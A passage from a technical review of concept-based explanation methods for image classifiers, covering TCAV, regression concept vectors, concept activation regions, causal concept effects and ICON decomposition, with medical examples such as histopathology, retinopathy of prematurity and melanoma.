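Graziani and colleagues then computed sensitivities for 300 Camelyon17 patches. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75, meaning that a step towards higher contrast raised the tumour probability for three quarters of the patches, but its Br of 0.25 was weak on that scale. Correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so nuclei with a smoother, more predictable texture shifted the network's output towards "normal".

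They repeated the analysis 30 times and tested whether the average scores differed from the values expected for a random direction (0.5 for TCAV and 0 for Br).

| Measure | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| ASM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The Euler number clearly failed under Br, but Graziani and colleagues judged that it passed under TCAV. This is the main evidence that Br protects against meaningless vectors, and it supports including R². However, the contrast with TCAV is weaker than it appears, because a corrected TCAV analysis would also have rejected the Euler number. Graziani and colleagues state a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction. Dividing by six concepts gives a threshold of 0.0017, and halving, as Kim and colleagues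 do, gives 0.005. TCAV's p-value for the Euler number was 0.01, which is above both thresholds.

The RCVs came from breast tissue, but the sensitivities came from lymph node tissue prepared in other laboratories. A vector that tracks nuclear area in breast tissue may track something else in lymph nodes, and measuring R² on the breast patches cannot reveal this.

As a preliminary check, Graziani and colleagues correlated each measure with the network's output on the 300 concept patches. Contrast had the largest coefficient, 0.41, and they note that the later scores agree with this analysis. The agreement is reassuring, but a plain correlation takes one line of code and needs no access to the network's internals, which raises the question of what the gradient adds. An experiment from 2026, described below, gives an answer.

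### How a regression can fit anything

With 300 patches and the 100,352 numbers of the last convolutional layer, least squares has far more unknown weights than equations, so it can almost always satisfy all the equations exactly. But different weights that fit the same patches can give different predictions for a new one. Suppose two patches have the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) and nuclear areas of 5 and 3. The weights (5, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2) both predict these areas perfectly, but for a new patch with the activation (1, 1, 0), the first set predicts an area of 8 and the second an area of 2.

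Random numbers in place of the areas would also fit perfectly. For example, 7 and −2 would give the weights (7, −2, 0). An R² of 1 on the patches used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the measure, and an RCV accepted on that basis could be an arbitrary direction.

The remedy is to compute R² on patches not used to fit the regression. On these patches R² can be negative, because the regression can do worse than predicting the mean every time. If three new patches have areas of 40, 50 and 60 and the regression predicts 60, 50 and 40, the squared errors add up to 800 and the squared deviations from the mean to 200, so R² = 1 − 4 = −3. A negative R² reverses the sign of Br, so a concept that lowers the probability appears to raise it. Setting negative R² values to zero avoids this.

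Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, address both the overfitting and the number of dimensions. They define the R² in Br as a measure of performance on unseen data and try two ways of improving it. The first is global pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its average or maximum. This reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048 and discards the position of each feature within the patch, which hardly matters for a measure like average nuclear area. The table gives the R² at a late layer of the histopathology network.

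| Measure | No pooling | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ASM | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Correlation | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Graziani and colleagues' conclusion that pooling makes the RCVs more robust for all concepts holds for the late layers but not for the two earliest. There, average pooling cut the R² of all four measures from 0.28–0.37 to zero.

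Even 2,048 numbers are far more than 300 patches can pin down, so pooling alone doesn't make the solution unique. That is the job of ridge regression, the other remedy. It minimises

Σ(c − **w**·**a**)² + λ‖**w**‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Among all the weight vectors that fit about equally well, ridge regression picks a short one, which depends less on the peculiarities of individual patches. In the small example, it would prefer (1, 1, 2), with a squared length of 6, to (5, 3, 0), with a squared length of 34. On top of pooling, the penalty brought modest gains at the late layer, where R² reached 0.71 for ASM and 0.68 for correlation.

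The penalty also affects the direction of **w**. If the activations and the measure are centred on their means, a very large λ turns **w** towards the covariance of the activations with the measure, which is the direction of the pattern. The λ with the best R² therefore may not give the best vector for computing sensitivities, and two analysts who use different penalties may report sensitivities with different signs.

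### The revised scores

With these changes, Graziani and colleagues repeated the histopathology analysis for the four measures that the network had encoded.

| Measure | TCAV score | Rescaled Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| ASM | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

The values for contrast and correlation are close to those of 2018. The result for area is odd because the two scores imply opposite directions. The TCAV score indicates that a step towards larger nuclei raised the tumour probability for only a third of the patches, but the positive Br implies that it raised the probability on average. Both can be true if the positive effects are larger than the negative ones.

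*Concept attribution* describes its explanations as in line with clinicians' guidelines, but the evidence is weak for nuclear area, which pathologists grade directly. The Nottingham system gives higher grades to larger nuclei, so one would expect a clear positive effect, and neither score shows one. The agreement is based on texture, which is less closely tied to the guidelines. The 2018 paper relates contrast to hyperchromatism, the dark staining of abnormal nuclei, but a uniformly dark nucleus can have low contrast.

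The 2020 paper also extends the method to more than two classes. It differentiates the logit of each class and computes a separate Br for every pair of output class and true class. The scores form a square matrix, in which the diagonal entries concern the correct output and the others concern mistakes. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the matrix for eccentricity suggested that stretching a 3 vertically makes the network more likely to classify it as a 5, 7 or 9. In principle, a pathologist could use such a matrix to identify which feature leads a network to confuse two grades of tumour.

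### One axis under several names

Graziani and colleagues tested the method on handwritten zeros and ones, where the results were predictable. They fitted RCVs for the number of black pixels and the number of white pixels. These always add up to the same total, so the vectors should point in opposite directions, and they did. Regressions on random numbers had an R² of zero or below, while those on eccentricity, perimeter and area had R² values of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.95.

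The scores were as follows.

| Measure | TCAV score | Rescaled Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0 | −1 |
| Eccentricity | 1 | 0.92 |
| Perimeter | 0 | −0.92 |

The TCAV scores of 0 for area and perimeter mean that increasing either one lowered the probability of "one" for every image, which agrees with the Br scores. Graziani and colleagues nevertheless comment that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant.

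This network's single hidden layer feeds the output directly, so the cancellation described above should apply and the rescaled Br should follow R². The ratio 0.91/0.95 is 0.96, fairly close to the reported 0.92. The signed Br scores thus seem to reflect how well the hidden layer encodes each measure.

The RCVs for eccentricity and perimeter illustrate a more general difficulty. The angle between them was 174 degrees, so they lie almost on the same line. Ones are elongated and have a short outline, while zeros are round and have a long one, so in a set of zeros and ones each measure mostly tells the digits apart. Both regressions therefore found the axis that separates the two classes. Such RCVs cannot show whether the network relies on elongation, outline length or something else that distinguishes a one from a zero.

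### Blood vessels in premature infants

The method's most developed clinical application is to retinopathy of prematurity. Doctors decide how to treat this disease by grading the retinal vessels as normal, pre-plus or plus, and plus disease usually requires prompt treatment. Researchers had long used hand-designed formulas to measure the vessels' curvature, width and tortuosity. In *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of retinopathy of prematurity*, Graziani, Brown and colleagues (2019) asked whether a deep network also relies on these features.

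Another network first extracted the vessels from each photograph, and the classifier received only the resulting black-and-white map. The classifier graded 81.5% of 985 test images correctly. Graziani and colleagues kept six of 143 candidate measures, all of which had helped a random forest, a simpler model, separate normal eyes from the rest. One is the cumulative tortuosity index, the length of a vessel divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A vessel 110 pixels long that connects points 100 pixels apart has an index of 1.1.

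Separate RCVs were fitted for normal eyes and for eyes with plus disease. Median curvature was the most relevant measure in both groups, with a rescaled Br of −1 for the "normal" output and 1 for the "plus" output. Mean vessel width followed, with scores of −0.99 and 0.56. Median tortuosity scored 0.56 for plus disease but almost 0 for normal eyes.

The signs match clinical knowledge, since curved and dilated vessels indicate disease. But the experiment was an easy test of the method. The classifier received only a map of vessels, so it had to use some property of their shape, and the six measures had already proved useful for the same diagnosis. Including an irrelevant measure would have tested whether the method could reject it.

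In normal eyes the regression for tortuosity failed, and Graziani and colleagues set its R² to zero, which makes Br zero whatever the sensitivities are. Their suggestion that only the "plus" output responds to tortuosity therefore needs particular care. Normal vessels may vary too little in tortuosity for a regression to find a direction for it. A Br near zero can mean that the network does not respond to a measure, that it responds inconsistently, or that the analyst did not find the measure's direction.

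In 2020, they fitted the RCVs to normal and plus cases together, and with average pooling the R² for median tortuosity rose to between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the layer. Pooling probably helped, but in a mixed set a layer could also reach a high R² by encoding only the diagnosis. Suppose tortuosity averages 1.05 in normal eyes and 1.20 in diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group and equal numbers in both. The difference between the groups then accounts for 69% of the total variance, so a layer that encodes only the diagnosis would reach an R² of 0.69. Computing R² separately within each group would distinguish the two explanations.

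The test set contained only 20 eyes with plus disease, which further limits the conclusions about the disease. If the sensitivities are normally distributed and the true ratio μ/σ is 2, an estimate from 20 images will typically fall between about 1.2 and 2.8, not counting any uncertainty in the RCV.

The retinopathy paper also offers explanations of single cases. The network misclassified one infant with plus disease as pre-plus, giving probabilities of 0.70 for pre-plus and 0.08 for plus. The sensitivities showed that higher curvature and tortuosity would have raised the probability of plus. A doctor could read this as a hint that the vessels were borderline, but one would expect the same result for almost any eye whose disease the network underestimated, since these measures generally raise the probability of plus.

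### Comparing layers with UBS

The size of a sensitivity depends on the layer, which makes it hard to say where in a network a concept matters most. Yeche, Harrison and Berthier addressed this in 2019 with a metric called uniform unit ball surface sampling (UBS). According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), they fitted RCVs for radiomic features, the standard numerical descriptions of shape and texture that software extracts from scans. Their networks classified mammogram patches with calcifications or masses. The review presents UBS as a remedy for the shortcomings of both Br and the TCAV score because its value does not depend on the layer.

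The surface of the unit ball is the set of all vectors of length 1. Random directions drawn from it give a baseline for comparing sensitivities across layers of different sizes. If a gradient has length g in a space of D dimensions, its component along a random direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of g/√D. With g = 2, the standard deviation is 0.2 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in 10,000. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.1 would have half the typical effect of a random direction in the smaller layer and five times the typical effect in the larger one. Dividing each sensitivity by its layer's standard deviation puts both on one scale and removes the layers' units.

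Such a comparison still assumes that the vector captures the concept. A poor RCV will look like a random direction in any layer, and a vector that follows the diagnosis instead of the radiomic feature will look highly relevant. A common scale is also still needed. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, object that analysts use one set of scores for categories and another for continuous measures, with no principled way to reconcile them. For example, a TCAV score for "microaneurysm present" and a Br for vessel width cannot go into one ranking. *ICON decomposition* instead expresses every concept's importance as a share of the variance in a layer.

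### Graded labels without measurements

Measuring nuclei or vessels requires outlining them, which takes time. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, which studies models that take images and text and answer in words. They use a version of CLIP to compute how similar each image is to a word, and treat the similarity as a graded measure of the concept. They then use ridge regression to predict this measure from the model's activations. The ridge penalty is necessary because they have a few hundred images and thousands of activations. They call the resulting vector a CAV, but it is effectively an RCV.

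The sensitivity is the derivative of the log probability of an answer such as "malignant". With two possible answers, this is (1 − p) times the derivative of the logit, so images the model confidently classifies as "malignant" get little weight and those it confidently classifies as "benign" get almost full weight. Janizek and colleagues rank the concepts by their average sensitivity over all images. Since the labels are free, they can test the 20,000 most common English words and a list of dermatological terms. With 20,000 tests, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0000025.

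They tested the method on artificial images with eight pairs of features, such as squares and circles or filled and empty shapes. For each pair, they trained models that relied on the features to different degrees and measured the true effect by changing the feature in the image. The scores correlated with the true effects at 0.53 overall and at more than 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The method failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom).

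Janizek and colleagues tested what the gradient adds to a plain correlation. They trained models on images in which one feature correlated positively with the label and another negatively, then analysed the models with images in which both features correlated positively with the label. The correlation between a feature and the model's output is misleading here because it depends on the new images as well as the model. For the feature that was negatively correlated in training, it gave the correct direction in 18% of 60 cases, while the gradient method did so in 92%. This is the best available support for the regression approach, although the experiment used images of simple shapes and a related method without the factor R².

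Janizek and colleagues applied the method to photographs of skin lesions and confirmed several of the resulting hypotheses by altering images. "Purpura/Petechiae", a term for small bleeds under the skin, ranked high among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant". The images with the highest values for this concept showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Adding such marks to pictures of skin raised the probability in the settings that the method had predicted, so the direction was useful even though its name was wrong. A measured nuclear area does not have this naming problem because a formula defines it, whereas the meaning of a similarity to a word depends on what CLIP has learned to associate with that word.

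### Whether physicians judged the explanations

None of these experiments shows that physicians understand RCV explanations or benefit from them. In 2018, Graziani and colleagues compared the scores with the Nottingham system themselves. In the retinopathy project, the developers' contact with ophthalmologists led to the choice of vessel measures, but no ophthalmologist rated the explanations. The subtitle of *Concept attribution* refers to explaining decisions to physicians, but the paper leaves a user evaluation to future work. Its prediction that doctors will gain confidence is based on an earlier study of an image-search tool. Janizek and colleagues checked their hypotheses on images rather than with clinicians reading the explanations.

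A profile in Computer Vision News (2022) credits Graziani's doctoral research with making explanations more understandable to physicians. The claim covers both RCVs and another method, which produces heatmaps that follow the outlines of nuclei. The RCV papers of 2018, 2019 and 2020 did not measure understanding. For retinopathy of prematurity, Coyner, Young and colleagues tested an AI tool on clinicians in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis*, but the clinicians received a single score for the severity of the vessel changes, without an explanation in terms of curvature, width or tortuosity.

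## Whether a high score shows that the network uses the concept

Suppose "microaneurysm" has a stable TCAV score of 0.9 for moderate retinopathy. To conclude from this that the network uses microaneurysms, one needs three more premises:

- The example photographs pick out microaneurysms, not something that accompanies them.
- The vector represents microaneurysms and no other concept.
- A derivative along the vector measures how much the prediction depends on microaneurysms.

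Any of these assumptions can be false even when the score is high and statistically significant. The conclusion that the network uses the concept also assumes that nobody has tampered with the analysis. Brown and Kvinge found in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) that an attacker can manipulate TCAV scores.

### The photographs that define the concept

Analysts usually take their examples from an existing labelled collection, and the choice of collection can greatly change the resulting CAV. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", they computed one CAV from a collection called ADE20k and another from a collection called Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of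 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08, an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have a similarity within 0.045 of zero, so the two vectors for a typical concept were barely more alike than random directions.

Two collections of examples can produce different vectors even when they show the same concept. Suppose a lesion raises two numbers in a layer by 1 each. If lighting disturbs the second number in one collection, the classifier trained on it will rely on the first number, and its vector will be close to (1, 0). If lighting disturbs the first number in the other collection, the vector there will be close to (0, 1). The two vectors will have a similarity of about 0, although both classifiers detect the same lesions. The difference of means would be (1, 1)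 in both collections. Some of the disagreement that Ramaswamy and colleagues found may therefore come from using a filter where a pattern was needed.

The choice of image collection also changed the results of a simpler method, which predicts the network's answer from the labelled contents of each photograph. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using concept examples that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist.

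The reference set can change the meaning of a vector just as much. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut, Noble and Gal trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular streaks. With random photographs as the reference set, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With photographs in which an expert had marked the feature as absent, they were right 60% to 75% of the time, but vectors with opposite meanings were now often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with every other concept.

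They suspect that the shared reference set is the cause, and geometry supports this. If the mean activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" form an equilateral triangle, the vectors "regular minus absent" and "irregular minus absent" meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine is therefore 0.5, because both vectors partly represent the presence of vascular structures.

There was little sign of a problem in the TCAV scores. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. Their caution is justified, because an analyst who saw only the scores would probably have reported that the network uses the same features as a dermatologist.

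Some concepts may also be too hard for the network to learn. Explaining "bathroom" with "toilet" assumes that the network recognises toilets and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear models to recognise concepts from another network's activations. They measured success by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On bird photographs, it was 2.3% for visual attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts in its explanation, including "toilet" at 39.9%.

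They argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict as a general rule, because poor labels can make a concept look hard to learn, and a network may combine several concepts that it detects unreliably. But if a concept is much harder to learn than the class, that is a good reason to suspect that the network recognises the class by other means.

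### Different layers, different answers

Even with good examples, a vector belongs to one layer, while the analyst wants to know about the whole network. *Explaining Explainability* defines two vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ for the same concept as consistent if a step along the first has the same effect as a step along the second. If f maps the activations of the earlier layer to those of the later one, this requires, for every input,

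f(**a** + **v**₁) = f(**a**) + **v**₂

Even a layer that replaces negative values with zero violates the condition. With f(a) = max(0, a), a step of 1 from 3 to 4 raises the output by 1, but a step from −2 to −1 leaves it at 0. No single **v**₂ matches both. Nicolson et al. prove that consistent vectors exist only if f is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly after each step of **v**₁. An ordinary network is unlikely to meet this condition.

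They then measured how often the scores conflict between layers. For each concept and class, they took the fraction p of layers in which the TCAV score exceeded the average for random vectors, and computed |2(p − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. For a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, the average was 0.87. In 14% of cases the result was 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The layers split evenly in 2.1% of cases.

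Layers usually agree about the direction of an effect, but they can disagree even when every layer encodes the concept well. Classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested in the ResNet-50. Yet the scores suggested that stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard" only at a late layer, and showed no sensitivity at earlier layers. The paper recommends computing CAVs at several layers, which can expose such a conflict but does not resolve it. In the melanoma network, for example, "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, and the accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point.

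### Concepts that share a direction

A vector for one concept can also respond to another. Nicolson and his co-authors call this entanglement. To study it in data where they knew how the concepts were associated, they generated Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain several objects, and controlled every object's colour, shape and texture. In one version, all combinations were equally common. In a second, only triangles could be red, and in a third, all triangles were red and no other objects were. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as CAVs for the same concept.

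Next, they examined networks that detect striped triangles. When all combinations were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" did too. The network still found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so they think the network probably did not use colour.

This experiment shows that a correlation in the training data can raise a score, but not whether the score is wrong. Perfect accuracy shows that the network does not need red to find a triangle. But since every red object was a triangle, red was reliable evidence and may have raised the network's triangle logit further. Changing a triangle from blue to red and measuring the change in the logit would show whether it did.

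Entanglement can also be negative. Vectors for different colours often pointed away from each other because an object has only one colour. The vector for "red" therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green". Similarly, a vector for one grade of a disease would partly represent the absence of the other grades. Rane and colleagues cite an example of positive entanglement from celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. Moving a generative model along the necktie direction also added facial hair.

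The recommended check is to tabulate the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors and compare the table with what the analyst knows about the concepts. This can reveal suspicious pairs only among the concepts she included.

### Position in the image

In a layer that keeps a grid of positions, a CAV can encode where a concept appears as well as what it is. To make the location visible, Nicolson and his co-authors put the CAV's numbers back into their grid and computed the length of the part belonging to each cell. Cells with a length near zero contribute almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity. When the concept photographs showed stripes only on the left, the cells with large lengths were also on the left.

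This dependence on position is a problem if the analyst wants a vector for stripes in general, but it can be useful. For a network trained to find striped triangles on the left, the vectors for "striped" and "triangle" on the left had high scores, while the scores for those on the right often did not differ from those of random vectors. An analyst could use the same method to test whether a network treats a lesion differently in different parts of an image.

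In the melanoma network, the vector for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example photographs made the classifier more accurate but barely changed where the vector was concentrated, so the imbalance seems to come partly from the network itself. Fitting the vector after global pooling would remove information about position, but it would also hide imbalances like this one.

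### Replacing the direction with a region

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object to the idea that a concept must have a direction at all. A network learns to make its classes separable by flat boundaries, but nothing in its training requires the same of a concept. Their example uses four animals, to which one can assign simple activations:

| Animal | Activation | Striped |
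|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, −1) | Yes |
| Zebra | (−1, 1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, 1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, −1) | No |

A straight line can separate any one of the four animals from the others, so the network can classify them all. But no straight line puts the tiger and zebra on one side and the lion and cow on the other. The striped and unstriped animals have the same mean activation, (0, 0), so the difference between the means is zero and gives the analyst no direction.

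Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They begin with a measure of closeness between activations, such as

κ(**a**, **a′**) = exp(−‖**a** − **a′**‖²)

For any activation, the method takes the average closeness to the concept examples and subtracts the average closeness to the reference examples. The result is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at the tiger's position and −0.48 at the lion's. For efficiency, the method trains a support vector machine with a curved boundary, based on the same measure of closeness. The concept activation region is the part of the space that this classifier assigns to the concept.

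On handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the curved classifiers were more accurate on new examples than flat ones, especially in later layers. But flat boundaries often work too. The "striped" classifiers for ResNet-50 were at least 96% accurate, so problems like the four-animal one can't have been common there.

The region also defines a new score, TCAR, the fraction of a class's inputs that lie inside it. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the proportion of each class that shows the concept according to human labels. The correlations on the three datasets were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For the American crow, the TCAV score suggested an association with yellow wings that does not exist.

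"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR describes the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. But TCAR measures how often a class's examples fall in the concept's region, and it uses no gradient to measure the concept's influence on the prediction. If every melanoma photograph had a ruler in it and the layer encoded rulers, TCAR would be 1 even if the rulers had no effect on the output. A region can therefore be better than a vector for testing whether a layer encodes a concept, but it does not show whether the network uses that concept.

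The same gap appears in their medical example, a network that predicts death from prostate cancer. Classifiers recovered the five clinical grades from the network's last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. But the network's inputs include the two Gleason scores that determine the grade, so its layers might preserve the grade even if the network hasn't learned the grade's clinical meaning.

### What a derivative leaves out

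Conceptual sensitivity measures only how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in activation, but a real lesion changes an activation by a finite amount. For example, let the logit be h = max(0, a − 2), where a is the activation. If a lesion raises a from 0 to 5, the logit rises from 0 to 3, even though its derivative at a = 0 is 0.

The step can also lead to activations that no photograph produces. Suppose two numbers in a layer are equal for every real photograph, and the logit is h = a₁. Adding any multiple of a₁ − a₂ gives

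h = a₁ + k(a₁ − a₂) = (1 + k)a₁ − ka₂

This doesn't change any prediction, because a₁ − a₂ is always zero, but it changes the gradient to (1 + k, −k). With k = 2, the sensitivity is 3 along (1, 0) and −2 along (0, 1), so the two lesion vectors from the earlier example would give opposite answers. The training photographs cannot determine k, so these answers don't show how the network treats real lesions. The sensitivity along (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which real activations vary, is 0.71 for any k.

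In a real network, the activations of photographs probably form a curved and uneven set, so no fixed direction follows it everywhere. Larger edits to activations may still be more realistic than edits to pixels. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, removed one concept's contribution from a network's description of an image and compared the result with blacking out or blurring the matching part of the picture. On collages of four small images, removing the concept kept the description closer to those of real images than editing the picture did, in all six networks. With fashion photographs, this was true only when the method divided the descriptions into about 200 or more concepts. The study concerns similarity between images, not classification, and an edit that stays closer to real data may still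 change other concepts.

### Changing the concept itself

One can avoid the step in activation space by changing the concept in the image. Goyal and colleagues defined a measure of this kind in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). For a concept C that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect on the output f of a classifier is

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

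Here E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept by intervening in the process that generates the images, rather than sorting existing images by whether they show the concept.

Suppose half the photographs show a lesion, and a hospital marker appears in 90% of the photographs with a lesion and 10% of those without. The network gives a disease probability of 0.9 for a lesion and 0.1 otherwise, and ignores the marker. Among existing photographs, the average probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 with the marker and 0.18 without it. The difference of 0.64 comes entirely from the lesions. If the marker is added to every photograph, or removed from every photograph, the average is 0.5 both times, so the marker's causal effect is 0.

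CaCE measures whether the network uses a concept much better than a derivative does, but it requires a way to generate the altered images. Adding a marker is easy, but it is harder to add a convincing microaneurysm without otherwise changing the surrounding vessel. Because CaCE is an average, it can also hide effects that cancel out, as a TCAV score of 0.5 can.

### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues propose a statistical alternative for when nobody can make such images. They attribute many false findings to analysing concepts one at a time, because each concept's score then includes the effects of everything that correlates with it. Their method, ICON decomposition, analyses all the concepts together and includes the outcome, such as the diagnosis, as one more variable. It measures how much of the variation in a layer each variable explains beyond what the stronger variables already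 explain.

The first step is partial least squares, a method for relating two large sets of correlated variables. It finds the weighted sum of the concepts and the weighted sum of the activations that have the highest covariance with each other. It then subtracts what this pair explains and finds the next pair, stopping when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The second step divides the credit for each pair among the original concepts. The program adds them to a regression in order of their weight, and each concept is credited only with the additional variance it explains. After summing over pairs and dividing by the layer's total variance, the shares satisfy

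share of concept 1 + share of concept 2 + … + unexplained share = 1

For example, suppose a number equals 0.6 times a lesion variable plus 0.5 times a marker variable, where both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The number's variance is 0.36 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.09. The rule takes the lesion first because it has the higher covariance with the number, and the lesion explains 1/1.09, or 92%, of the variance. The marker gets the remaining 8%, although its coefficient is almost as large. Swapping the two coefficients would give the marker 92%. The rule suppresses false positives, as Rane and colleagues intend, but it can also hide a shortcut that correlates with a legitimate concept.

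Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images for which they knew each concept's true share of the variance. Of 100 concepts, only 15 influenced the image, and 60 others merely correlated with one of those 15. The researchers measured error as the total disagreement between estimated and true shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the two hidden layers examined, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15). When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes assigned 8 to 12 times as much importance to the irrelevant ones, while the importance ICON assigned them barely changed. The comparison with CAVs and probes is somewhat unfair, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because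 those methods are not designed to estimate shares of variance.

A test on skin photographs is closer to the problem of the hospital marker. Rane and colleagues added the circular frame of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs and trained a network on each version. ICON measured how much of the final output the concepts explained, and the lens's share of that total rose from about 0% to 43%. The networks' real reliance on the lens also rose, and in the last network that reliance accounted for 7 percentage points of accuracy.

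They then audited the network that had never seen the lens, using photographs in which the lens appeared with melanoma increasingly often. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe assigned it up to 12%, and the scores for both kinds of CAV stayed high. For a timestamp that no network had seen, the difference-of-means CAV gave about 9%, and the CAV based on the classifier's normal gave between 0.5% and 11%.

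The list contained 18 variables, so each would get 5.6% if all scored equally. Rane and colleagues converted TCAV scores to their distance from 0.5, so an irrelevant concept that happens to score 0 or 1 gets the highest possible importance. They also assumed that a network cannot depend on an object absent from its training data. Such an object can still change the network's output, so comparing the output with and without the lens would have been a more direct test.

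Follow-up tests checked ICON's results on brain scans, where the right answer was unknown. ICON attributed the output of a network for detecting binge drinking mainly to the person's sex. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced its accuracy from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a network that estimates age, ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to actual age and left 22% unexplained. Probes also ranked employment status, sex and household income highly. A separate statistical test checked whether the network's estimates still depended on a concept after accounting for age and seven other concepts. It found such dependence for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, but not for employment status, sex or household income.

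ICON is still observational, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. A concept's share of the logit's variance also doesn't measure its importance to an individual patient. If a marker appears in 1% of photographs and raises the logit by 3, it contributes a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 9 = 0.09. That is about 2% of a total variance of 4, yet the marker could determine the diagnosis for every patient who has it.

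### Replies on behalf of concept vectors

*Explaining Explainability* does not advise against CAVs, and an analyst can do a lot to make the inference from a high score more reliable. For example, a relative CAV that contrasts microaneurysms with haemorrhages photographed by the same camera largely rules out the camera as an explanation for the score, but it doesn't show whether the network uses either lesion.

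Matched reference sets help the analyst test a single concept. For example, choosing healthy eyes photographed with the same camera, in patients of similar age, reduces the effect of camera and age on the difference of means. Matching works only for recorded variables and requires overlap between the groups. The melanoma vectors show that even a sensible reference set can affect what the vector represents.

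Synthetic images such as Elements help in choosing between methods because the correct answer is known. A method that fails on coloured triangles deserves little trust on retinal images, but success on triangles is weaker evidence because real concepts are less distinct. Inserting an object into real photographs, as in the test with the microscope lens, is a good compromise.

Interventions offer the best protection, since they test the prediction directly. An analyst can use the TCAV score to select a few candidates from hundreds of concepts, then edit images or collect new ones to test those candidates. The score then doesn't need to prove anything by itself, but it must not miss important concepts, and none of the experiments above measured how often it misses them.

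### A marker beside every lesion

Imagine a hospital where technicians place a small marker next to every lesion before taking a photograph. The network learned from these photographs, and the analyst's concept set comes from the same archive. Let L be 1 if there is a lesion and M be 1 if there is a marker, and let a layer encode the two as **a** = (L, M). Three networks might have learned the following logits:

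| Photograph | Uses the lesion: 2L | Uses the marker: 2M | Requires both: 2LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and marker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lesion, marker erased | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No lesion, marker added | 0 | 2 | 0 |

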